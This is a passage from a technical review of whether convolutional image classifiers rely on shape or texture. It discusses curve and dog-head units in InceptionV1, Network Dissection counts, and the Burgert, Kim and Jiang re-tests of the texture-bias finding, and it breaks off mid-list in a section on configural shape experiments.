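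In a real network, the equivalent of S is a pattern spread over many units. An experimenter could find it with a probe, change the activations only along that pattern, and measure the effect on the original classifier. The removal experiments of Islam and colleagues show why this test needs controls. Any large change to the activations does damage, so the experimenter would need to check that a change of the same size in a random direction has less effect, and that a texture probe gives the same reading before and after the change along the pattern.

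Esser and colleagues built an additional network that could help with this. It translates a layer's activations into separate factors, one for each concept, and can translate them back without loss. An experimenter could replace the shape factor of one photograph with that of another, translate the result back, and run the rest of the classifier. Because the new shape factor would come from a real photograph, the classifier would be less likely to fail only because the activations were unlike any produced in training.

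## Single units that respond to curves, wheels and heads

A probe combines the activations of a whole layer to detect something the experimenter chose in advance. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) started from single units instead. They tried to work out what each unit responds to, then read the weights between units to see how the network computes that response. They were partly responding to the texture experiments. They wrote that many of the sceptical papers were careful, but that people often concluded from them that networks recognise only texture.

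Their network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. When a network with this architecture was tested on cue-conflict images, its answer matched the texture in about 69 per cent of the cases where it matched either the shape or the texture. If such a network also contains units for curves, wheels and heads, it computes at least some shape information despite its preference for texture.

### What makes a curve detector respond

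The best-studied units are ten curve detectors in an early layer called mixed3b. Each prefers curves at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. A quarter of a circle that size is about 85 pixels across, far too wide for a BagNet-33 patch. Within one patch, the curve would bend away from a straight line by only about 2 pixels. But such an arc is still local shape, since it could belong to a wheel, a cup or an animal's back.

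Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. The most effective curves raised a unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet photographs. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, but the response grew as the corner became rounder. Filling or colouring the curves made little difference, and Cammarata and colleagues claim the same for texture. If that also holds for style transfer, these units would respond to the curve of a cat's back even when it is rendered with the texture of elephant skin. However, barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

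One of the researchers sorted over 800 crops of natural images by hand, without seeing how strongly unit 379 had responded to each. The strongest responses came almost entirely from curves at the right orientation. Weak responses were much more common and came from a mixture of images, so Cammarata and colleagues weighted each response by its size. With this weighting, three responses of 300 count as much as 90 responses of 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of unit 379's activity.

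Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45 per cent to labelling errors and noise, because pictures of what had excited the unit revealed faint curves in many of the images labelled as having none. This evidence is weaker than the test with artificial curves. They made the pictures from the preceding layer's contributions to unit 379, and that layer has its own curve detectors, so the pictures could easily make a curve look clearer than it is in the photograph.

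### Reading the weights and rebuilding the units

Each of these units uses a 5×5 filter to combine smaller curve detectors from the previous layer. The weights from detectors with a similar orientation are positive along an arc and slightly negative or near zero elsewhere. The weights from detectors for curves facing the opposite way are negative along the arc.

A simplified filter with 3 by 3 positions shows how this works:

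| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If small curves give a response of 2 at each of the three positions with a weight of 1, the total is 6. If the same three responses lie along the bottom row, the total is 0. A Gram matrix would be the same in both cases because it ignores position, but this unit's response depends on how the pieces of a contour fit together, at least within its receptive field.

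Olah and colleagues say the real weights include many smaller ones whose role they don't understand. Their diagrams also merge two successive filters into one and leave out the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

The best check on their account is therefore the set of curve detectors that Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built by hand in *Curve Circuits* to replace the learned ones. According to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. On artificial curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-built detectors responded much like the learned ones. A mistaken account of how the weights work would be unlikely to produce such a match. The hand-built detectors handle colour and texture less well than the learned ones, so the account is incomplete in the respect that matters most for cue-conflict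 images.

### A car detector and two views of a dog's head

A unit in mixed4c, a later layer, responds to cars. Its weights favour windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom, so it should respond less to a picture with the wheels above the windows. This is evidence that the network is sensitive to the arrangement of parts, which the silhouette and BagNet experiments had put in doubt. The next layer has no dedicated car detector and instead spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

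The dog-head circuit runs through four layers. One group of units responds to heads facing left, a mirrored group responds to heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. Some of these units respond to a head joined to a neck only if the head is on the correct side. Later units combine the two groups and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised by this, because the network could have just detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They add that some connections bypass the left and right groups, so the later units may partly detect heads that way too.

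They support these descriptions with feature visualisation, in which a program changes the pixels of an image step by step to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. Unlike the pictures of Zeiler and Fergus, the result does not depend on a particular photograph. Olah asks whether one supposed dog-head unit might detect only snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The visualisation contained a snout, eyes and fur in what he calls a global structure, which he takes as confirmation that the unit detects something more like a head.

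The picture is good evidence that these features excite the unit, since the program added them for that purpose, but weaker evidence that the unit needs them all or needs them in that arrangement. If fur alone produced 90 per cent of the maximum response, the program would still add eyes and a snout to gain the last 10 per cent. Olah and colleagues also describe the geometry in one dog-head visualisation as impossible, so such a picture is a poor guide to the layout the unit requires. Comparing the unit's responses to intact heads, scrambled heads and patches of fur would answer Olah's question more directly.

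Cammarata and colleagues raise another problem, which is that a visualisation shows only what activates a unit most strongly, and the unit might respond weakly to something quite different. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. For the curve detectors, they generated several different visualisations, and all of them showed curves. They also checked the weak responses, which makes their case for curves much stronger than the case for dog heads.

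### How shape units and texture answers can coexist

A unit can be sensitive to shape and still need the right surface. Suppose a dog-head unit adds 2 for eyes, 2 for a snout below them and 2 for fur, then subtracts 5 and replaces a negative total with zero:

| Image | Eyes | Snout below the eyes | Fur | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Same dog with the snout moved above the eyes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
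| Dog with elephant skin | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This unit depends on the arrangement of the face, but it does not respond to a cue-conflict image. Units that respond to elephant skin would be active across the whole picture, including the background, and the network would classify the picture as "elephant". The real dog-head units may work like this unit, since their visualisations include fur. Recording their responses to cue-conflict images would show whether they do.

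Units for simpler shapes might still respond when the texture changes but carry too little weight, like S in the sum S + 3T. They also may not favour the shape's class. The curve detectors respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve, and one suggested reason is that this helps later units detect fur. Texture can also help a network find shape. InceptionV1 has units that respond to boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas, which often occur at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Dividing the units into a shape group and a texture group would therefore miss much of what they do.

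The two lines of research probably used copies of GoogLeNet with different weights. Gorton (2024) notes in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* that the studies of single units used the original network, released for TensorFlow. Geirhos and colleagues cite two other libraries, PyTorch and Caffe, which suggests that they tested a separately trained copy. The figure of 69 per cent is therefore only an estimate for the network with the known curve detectors. The difference is unlikely to change the argument, because Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, architectures that also had a texture bias.

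### Counting texture, part and object units

In 2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 units quite well. They understood about 80 per cent of the units in the early layers, so most of the unexplained units were in the later ones. The researchers chose the car and dog-head units as examples, so these may not be typical.

An earlier method avoids this choice by scoring every unit in a layer. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) collected images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the regions where its responses were in the top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the regions where each concept occurred. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of pixels in both regions by the number in either, as Islam and colleagues later did.

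A unit counts as a detector for the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each would pass with only 8 pixels in common (8/192 ≈ 0.042). In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, MIT CSAIL lists 102 of 256 units above the threshold, including one for wheels with an overlap of 0.13 and one for heads with 0.08.

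A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), gives counts for each layer of such an AlexNet. These come from people who described the image patches that excited each unit most, not from the overlap score:

| Layer | Units people could interpret | Texture | Part | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 53 | 0 | 22 |
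| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64 | 13 | 109 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 72 | 17 | 127 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 23 | 16 | 114 |

(The remaining units responded to colours, materials or scenes.)

Texture units fall from 42 per cent of the interpretable units in layer 2 to 12 per cent in layer 5, while object units rise from 17 to 59 per cent. This resembles the progression in the shape hypothesis, but an object unit need not detect shape. If the patches that activate a unit most all show dogs, people will probably call it a dog unit, even if it responds only to fur. People labelled one unit in layer 4 "windows", while the automatic method chose the texture "chequered". The counts also can't be carried over directly to the networks in the cue-conflict test, because this network learned to classify scenes. Bau and colleagues found more distinct detectors in networks trained on scenes than in those trained on ImageNet.

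The list of concepts has no category for contours, so a perfect curve detector would score badly or be labeled as something that often contains curves. Bau and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a unit can't score well for a concept missing from their images.

They also showed that a layer can hold the same information with far fewer concepts that have a matching unit. They applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all the units. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent, although the later layers could undo the rotation exactly and give the same answers. So a count of shape units depends on how a network divides its information among units. The layer with the values T + S and T − S, for example, had no unit for shape alone.

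Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors. The units missed many images of their object and responded to many images without it. This is a serious objection to treating such a unit as the network's recogniser for an object, but a weaker objection to the idea that the unit contributes some evidence, which the network could combine with evidence from many other units.

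### Separating features that share units

Examining units one at a time can miss features that a network spreads over several of them. Gorton looked for such features in InceptionV1's first five layers with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features. For an activation vector x, they compute

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the pattern of activity for feature *i*, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises the total strength of the features, which encourages the autoencoder to explain each activation with only a few of them.

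The original ten curve detectors left gaps at some orientations, and several of Gorton's new features filled them. Another unit responded to boundaries, and responded more strongly when one side was fur. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one, both with the same orientation. This suggests that a single unit can mix a contour signal, which relates to shape, with a surface signal, which relates to texture.

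Some of the separation depends on the experimenter's settings. One unit that responds to curves in two directions split into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. With a stronger penalty, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve ones grew. Gorton calls the work a very early report. It gives examples but no systematic count, so it doesn't show how often shape and texture share units. It describes what the features respond to but doesn't measure their effect on the network's answers.

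### Removing units and checking the answer

Andrade (2025) measured that kind of effect for whole categories by pruning a vision network and testing whether the remaining circuits still worked on new images. With an average sparsity of 45.3 per cent, the circuits kept 90.9 per cent of the full network's accuracy. This is evidence that a category can depend on only part of a network, but it doesn't separate the parts that carry shape from those that carry texture.

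Olah's talk describes a more specific test on InceptionV1. When the researchers removed the unit for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. The slides give no error rates and no comparison with removing other units. If animals facing left were unaffected, the loss of a fur signal would be a poor explanation, because fur looks much the same whichever way the animal faces. The network would then be using something about how the head and neck are arranged, even in ordinary photographs where fur was also visible.

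## Two re-tests that dispute the texture finding

Two studies conclude that the cue-conflict images make ImageNet-trained networks look more dependent on texture than they are. In 2025, Burgert and colleagues weakened shape, texture or colour in photographs and measured how many photographs a network still classified correctly. Like the removal of InceptionV1's unit for a right-facing head and neck, this tested what a network uses when shape and texture agree. In 2026, Kim and colleagues replaced the cue-conflict images with separate images for shape and for texture, in a test they call REFINED-BIAS.

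### Objections to the cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues object that the texture pictures contain more than texture. When style transfer gives a boat the texture of chairs, it also copies the chairs' colours and parts of their outlines.

Kim and colleagues looked for this leak by comparing networks' accuracy on each category across different kinds of image. If style transfer separates shape from texture properly, the shapes that networks recognise best in cue-conflict images should also be the ones they recognise best as silhouettes and edge drawings. Their accuracy on textures should be unrelated to either. Instead, accuracy on shapes correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but hardly with accuracy on silhouettes, and accuracy on textures correlated somewhat with both. This is suggestive at most, because there were only 16 categories and networks may find some of them easier in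 any form.

Texture also fills the background. Burgert and colleagues argue that this larger area favours the texture's category because networks add up local evidence over the whole picture. Consistent with this argument, Geirhos and colleagues found a weaker texture preference with texture-filled silhouettes on a white background.

Burgert and colleagues also object that the people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues had told one group to answer by texture, and that group still favoured shape, but presumably its members clicked on the same icons. Repeating the test with words on the buttons would show whether the icons influenced people's answers, but would not affect the networks' results.

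Kim and colleagues add that the two cues are often not equally visible. In one image, elephant skin covers a keyboard so thoroughly that the keyboard is unrecognisable. When they asked 22 people to name both cues in cue-conflict images, people got the shape right 78 per cent of the time and the texture only 42 per cent. This supports the suspicion that people almost always chose shape partly because the textures were hard to recognise. If anything, the networks' behaviour is more striking as a result, because they classified images by textures that people often could not identify.

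Kim and colleagues show how the shape-bias ratio hides weak recognition by comparing two networks. One names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent, and the other names the shape in 80 per cent and the texture in 20 per cent. Both have a shape bias of 80 per cent, although the first rarely recognises either.

They also object to scoring only some of the 1,000 classes. Suppose a network's top three guesses for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. If only "cat" and "dog" count, the network appears to have recognised a cat, although its first guess was "rabbit".

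Kim and colleagues' overall averages imply that this restriction more than doubles shape bias, but their results for individual networks show a much smaller effect. ResNet-50's shape bias rises from 19 to 22 per cent, and the average over 14 convolutional networks rises from about 17 to about 20 per cent. The restriction increases measured shape bias in both sets of results, so it can't explain why the networks seemed to prefer texture.

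### Weakening one cue at a time

Cue-conflict images exist only for everyday objects, and Burgert and colleagues wanted a test that works for any kind of picture. Their project began as an attempt to compare networks trained on everyday photographs with networks trained on satellite images, according to *Rethinking how models "see"*, a report from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where three of the four researchers work.

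For their main experiment, they took 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories in ImageNet, 800 in all. They mostly chose the ones that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so the pictures were unusually easy for that network. They then altered each photograph in four ways:

- To weaken global shape, they cut it into a 3-by-3 grid of tiles, each about 75 pixels wide, and shuffled them.
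- To weaken local shape as well, they shuffled a 6-by-6 grid of tiles about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths faint patterns such as fur but keeps strong edges fairly sharp.
- To remove colour, they turned the photograph grey.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise. They chose among 16 written category names and could also answer "not clear". For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in a category, and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total was above 0.5. These are the percentages of their original accuracy that people and networks kept:

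| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture filter | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| CLIP transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

(ConvNeXtV2, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 are more recent convolutional networks.)

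The filter reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, while shuffling the small tiles reduced it by nearly three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude from this that CNNs are "not inherently texture-biased but predominantly rely on local shape features". Shuffling the small tiles also reduced people's accuracy the most, but by far less than it reduced the standard ResNet-50's.

The cut-off of 0.5 slightly exaggerates the drop because it counts low-confidence correct answers as wrong. When the category with the highest total was counted as the answer instead, ResNet-50 kept 36 per cent of its accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle and 84 per cent with the filter.

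The choice of task matters more. When Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept only 62 per cent of its accuracy with the filter, averaged over the classes, and 24 per cent after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Fine texture therefore matters much more than the 80 per cent figure suggests, probably because the full task includes many similar classes, such as breeds of dog. Shuffling still did more damage than filtering for 88 per cent of the classes. It did unusually little damage to classes such as zebra, guacamole and stone wall, as one would expect, since a piece of stone wall looks much the same wherever it lies.

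### Newer training and other kinds of picture

The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, so training must account for the rise from 28 per cent in one to 62 per cent in the other after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues suggest that longer training and more varied images make a network more likely to use more than local shape.

Another possible reason is familiarity with cut-up pictures. The newer training includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, creating straight seams like those between shuffled tiles. Burgert and colleagues tested twelve networks, eight of which trained with CutMix according to the paper's list of training settings. These eight kept 44 to 76 per cent of their accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle, and the other four kept 22 to 42 per cent. This is only a correlation because the networks differ in many other ways,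 and the list comes from scattered public sources. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge more generally that similarities between training and test images may affect their results.

They also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five collections of medical images and five of satellite images. Shuffling hurt these networks less than it hurt networks trained on everyday photographs. Removing colour caused a substantial loss on most of the medical collections, the exception being a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. On the satellite images, the filter caused large losses and removing colour caused noticeable ones.

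The satellite results are a useful check on the method because they show that the filter can remove something a network needs. But it may not have been texture, because a house in a satellite image may be only a few pixels wide, and the filter can blur small shapes as easily as a surface pattern.

### Whether shuffling and filtering do what they should

Burgert and colleagues scored how much texture and shape each alteration leaves. The texture score combines the variation within 11-pixel squares with the share of fine detail in the whole image. The shape score measures how well the edges match those in the original photograph. An unaltered photograph scores 1 on both:

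| Alteration | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 6-by-6 shuffle | 1.00 | 0.18 |

By these scores, the filter removes about half the texture, while the shuffle removes more than four fifths of the shape. The comparison between 80 and 28 per cent is therefore between a mild treatment and a severe one. The filter also leaves some of the most useful textures largely intact. It preserves strong edges, so it has little effect on a zebra's stripes, and it averages over only about 12 pixels, so it can't smooth away a pattern much coarser than that.

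Shuffling breaks up coarse patterns. If a texture consists of bottles 50 pixels apart, tiles 37 pixels wide will cut through most of them. The texture score hardly changes when this happens because it measures only fine detail. The score is also capped at 1, so if the new edges between tiles raised the amount of fine detail by 30 per cent, it would still be 1.00.

The low shape score is also hard to interpret, because it compares edges position by position. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that shifting a whole photograph sideways by five pixels sharply lowers such scores, although the object looks the same. Shuffling moves almost every tile, so the score would fall even if the contours inside the tiles stayed intact.

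To test the effect of the false edges, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines between shuffled tiles onto photographs that they had not shuffled. These are the percentages they report:

| Network | Grid | Lines only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 4 by 4 | 81 | 55 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 8 by 8 | 54 | 7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 by 4 | 96 | 86 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 91 | 35 |

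The lines alone reduce the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about two fifths as much as shuffling does on the 4-by-4 grid, and about half as much on the 8-by-8 grid. False edges therefore probably explain much of the drop from shuffling, though Burgert and colleagues are right that they can't explain all of it. Some of the damage from the lines may have other causes, since the lines on the finer grid cover about 12 per cent of the picture and interrupt real contours. ConvNeXtV2 provides stronger evidence that rearrangement itself matters, because the lines barely affect it and shuffling still removes most of its accuracy.

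### How 28 per cent fits with the BagNets

BagNet-33 classifies most ImageNet photographs from patches 33 pixels wide, slightly smaller than the tiles in the 6-by-6 grid. If such local evidence is enough, it may seem odd that shuffling the tiles reduces ResNet-50's performance so much.

The difficulty disappears once we count how many patches survive. A 33-pixel patch fits inside a 37-pixel tile in only 5 of 37 positions across and 5 of 37 positions down, so the share of patches that lie entirely within one tile is

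(5/37)² ≈ 0.02

The other 98 per cent contain at least one seam, with unrelated pieces of the photograph on either side. The same calculation for other patch sizes gives these percentages of intact patches:

| Patch width | 3-by-3 grid | 6-by-6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 80 | 61 |
| 17 pixels | 62 | 32 |
| 33 pixels | 33 | 2 |

BagNet-33 might therefore do badly on the 6-by-6 grid too, even though it cannot detect how distant parts fit together. Burgert and colleagues did not test a BagNet. Testing one would show how large a drop to expect from a network that uses only local evidence.

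The fall to 28 per cent is therefore compatible with a network that depends on patches about 33 pixels wide. It doesn't show whether the network uses a beak or a coarse pattern of feathers in those patches, because a seam damages both. It is evidence against the idea that ResNet-50 needs only very fine texture, because most of that texture survives within the tiles. The results with texturised photographs also suggest that seams matter. VGG-16 lost only 11 points when Brendel and Bethge scrambled the layout of photographs without cutting them into tiles, though their method favoured VGG networks.

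*The Shape of Events* gives another reason to distinguish shuffling tests from cue-conflict tests. It included a network whose training on Stylized-ImageNet had raised its shape bias. When the tiles of an image were shuffled or rotated, this network's accuracy fell in much the same way as an ordinary network's. Preferring the shape's category in a cue-conflict image evidently does not make a network depend more on shapes being continuous across a picture.

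### Comparing equal amounts of damage

Jiang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Burgert and colleagues when they tried to make the treatments equally severe. They built a set of 800 photographs in the same 16 categories, but used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and grid distortion to weaken shape. Grid distortion pulls the picture in different directions at different places, as if it were printed on rubber, so it creates no seams.

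They measured severity by how much harder the categories become to tell apart:

1. A fixed program, with no neural network in it, measures the strength of patterns at several scales in each region of a photograph.
2. A statistical method finds the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the original photographs.
3. For each set of pictures, Jiang and colleagues calculate J, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them.
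4. They compare J before and after an alteration:

damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks the researchers tested kept less accuracy with blur than with distortion. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

Matching the damage is sensible, but it may not be the main reason for the reversal. At one typical setting, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept less accuracy with blur (64 per cent) than with distortion (72 per cent), as did three of the other four networks. Much of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of alterations.

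Both alterations affect more than one cue. Blur softens contours as well as surfaces, and can erase thin parts such as a bird's legs. Distortion bends an eye or a wheel but leaves it recognisable, so a network that relied entirely on local shape might still perform quite well. The measure of damage is also limited, because a simple program may depend on quite different details from those a network uses. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks, photographs and measurements they chose.

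Together, the two studies show that whether networks appear to rely more on shape or texture can depend on how each cue is weakened. Neither result is strong enough to settle which cue ordinary networks rely on more. In both studies, losing colour harmed the ordinary ResNet-50 least.

### How REFINED-BIAS works

Kim and colleagues avoided images in which shape and texture cues conflict. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clock, hourglass and iPod, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry, honeycomb and cheetah. They collected 300 photographs of each class, 6,000 in total.

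For the shape images, a program blurred the inside of the object to suppress surface detail, then drew the object's contours. For the texture images, it rearranged patches of four sizes that contained none of the object's outer boundary. People then removed any faulty images.

A network's score for each cue is the average reciprocal rank of the correct class. For N images, with the correct class at rank rᵢ out of 1,000 for image *i*,

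sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

The texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. Suppose a network sees four images of each kind:

| | Ranks of the correct class | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Shape images | 1, 2, 5, 10 | (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.45 |
| Texture images | 1, 1, 2, 4 | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4 ≈ 0.69 |

Its texture preference is 0.69 / (0.45 + 0.69), or about 0.60. If a much worse network had all its ranks ten times as high, both of its sensitivities would be a tenth as large, but its texture preference would still be 0.60. Because the preference is a ratio, it has the same weakness as shape bias, so Kim and colleagues also report the two sensitivities.

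The new images are much easier to recognise. In a study with 66 people, accuracy was 99 per cent for shape and 87 per cent for texture. Kim and colleagues also measured how well people agreed with each other, using Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the new images, kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the cue-conflict images. Convolutional networks also did better on the new images, and on average their first guess was right for 46 per cent of the new shape images and 63 per cent of the new texture images.

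### A preference of 0.49 instead of 0.77

Kim and colleagues give ResNet-50 a texture preference of 0.49, against 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. They see this as agreeing with Burgert and colleagues that the network does not depend strongly on texture. Their detailed results, from which the next table comes, give very slightly higher figures:

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Texture preference, new images | Texture preference, cue-conflict images |
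|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The BagNet results give some reason to trust the images. BagNet-9, whose patches are too small to contain most shapes, recognises almost none of the contours but does very well on the textures.

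ResNet-50 has more than twice BagNet-33's shape sensitivity. Higher overall accuracy can't easily explain this, because BagNet-33 does better on the textures. ResNet-50 therefore probably uses pieces of contour that don't fit into a 33-pixel patch. This supports Burgert and colleagues' claim that shape matters to the network, but it doesn't show how large those pieces are or whether their arrangement matters. The unfamiliar white lines on black may also have lowered BagNet-33's score more than ResNet-50's.

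The two numbers, 0.49 and 0.77, could both be right because they measure different things. The simple network that computes S + 3T shows how. Its total for "cat" is 1 from a cat's outline alone and 3 from cat fur alone. It answers "cat" both times, so its two sensitivities are equal and its texture preference is 0.5. Yet when the outline and the surface disagree, it always answers with the surface's class. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network recognises each cue alone. "Preference" is a misleading name for this, because the test never puts the two cues in conflict.

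The figure of 0.49 is even harder to interpret because the shape and texture classes are different. It compares how well ResNet-50 recognises an hourglass by its contours with how well it recognises a strawberry by its surface, so a different choice of classes could move the result in either direction. The figure is therefore more useful for comparing networks on the same images than for showing that one network gives both cues equal weight.

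Kim and colleagues chose distinctive classes so that a network's failure would not just reflect a poor cue. When they also tried classes that neither shape nor texture identifies clearly, none of the training methods they expected to increase shape preference had a statistically significant effect. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. This is reasonable for a test, but the results may not apply to the many ImageNet classes that a person would recognise by a mixture of shape and texture.

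They also applied Burgert and colleagues' measure to ResNet-50s with different training. The measure did not show the increase in shape preference that they expected from methods such as training on repainted images, and they count this against it. That seems unfair, because a network can learn to favour shape when shape and texture conflict without depending more on shape in ordinary photographs, so a test can give different results from the cue-conflict test without being wrong.

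### Results and words

Nobody in this dispute has overturned the original result. Kim and colleagues retested ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images and found about the same texture preference as Geirhos and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues say that this preference and Burgert and colleagues' result are "not inherently contradictory", because one test measures which cue the network follows when the two conflict and the other measures what happens when a cue is missing.

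Burgert and colleagues also reject the view that CNNs are "inherently" biased towards texture, which is a stronger claim than the original one. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves shown that the same ResNet-50 architecture can learn to prefer shape, so they did not regard the bias as a fixed property of convolution. The stronger claim does appear in later work, such as Girija's *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026), which still takes a "strong inductive texture bias" as the problem to solve. Geirhos and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either re-test.

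Burgert and colleagues' results conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues on whether losing texture or losing shape does more harm in ordinary photographs. More precise definitions alone would not resolve this conflict. Researchers would need to use alterations that affect one cue at a time, or at least test several alterations on the same networks and photographs.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define it as any region with the same statistics throughout, which includes a wall of clocks. Burgert and colleagues define it as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, and count the contours of each clock as local shape. Kim and colleagues define it as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and they too treat recognisable objects in a texture picture as leaked shape. If a network classifies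 an aeroplane covered in clocks as "clock", the three groups would agree on what the network did but disagree about whether to call it a response to texture or to local shape.

This change of name can explain only part of the texture preference, because it applies mainly to the man-made categories. The animal textures are typically skin or fur, which would count as texture under all three definitions, so ResNet-50's answer of "Indian elephant" to the cat with elephant skin is hard to describe as a response to local shape. Comparing the networks' shape bias on images with animal textures and images with textures made of small objects would show how much of the original result depends on the definition of texture.

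## Images made of the same patches in two arrangements

A beak, a patch of fur and a tiny clock are all local cues, so deciding which of them to call texture doesn't settle whether networks also use the arrangement of an object's parts. Shuffling tiles can't settle this either, because it creates false edges and cuts through parts as well as moving them. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead used images made of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one order and another animal in a different order. Two earlier studies had tested the use of arrangement in simpler ways.

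### Animals with one half reversed

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, altered animal silhouettes to disrupt the arrangement but preserve local features. They cut each silhouette in two along a horizontal line, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves, so a bear facing left would have legs that face right. York University, where Elder works, calls the results "Frankensteins". According to eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, these images confused people but not the networks.

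This is a cleaner test than the scrambled silhouettes of 2018, because a single cut damages much less of the contour. But the bear's head is intact and the correct answer is still "bear", so a network that recognises bears by their heads would be right whether or not it registered which way the legs face. Doshi and colleagues add that flipping has no effect on symmetrical shapes, and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

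### Learning relations between shapes

Baker and colleagues tested whether training could teach networks to use the relations between parts of a shape. In earlier work, they had trained networks to tell squares from circles, then shown them squares with sides made of small curves and circles made of small corners. The networks consistently classified the squares as circles and the circles as squares, so they had learned the local pieces of contour instead of the overall form.

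In 2023 they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, which had already learned ImageNet, on three new tasks:

- **Same or different.** Each image contained two closed outlines, and the network had to report whether they had the same shape. The 20,000 training images used 20 invented shapes in varying positions and sizes.
- **Inside or outside.** A dot lay inside or outside the only closed figure in the image, among loose fragments of contour.
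- **More or fewer sides.** One of two polygons contained a dot, and the network had to report whether that polygon had more sides than the other.

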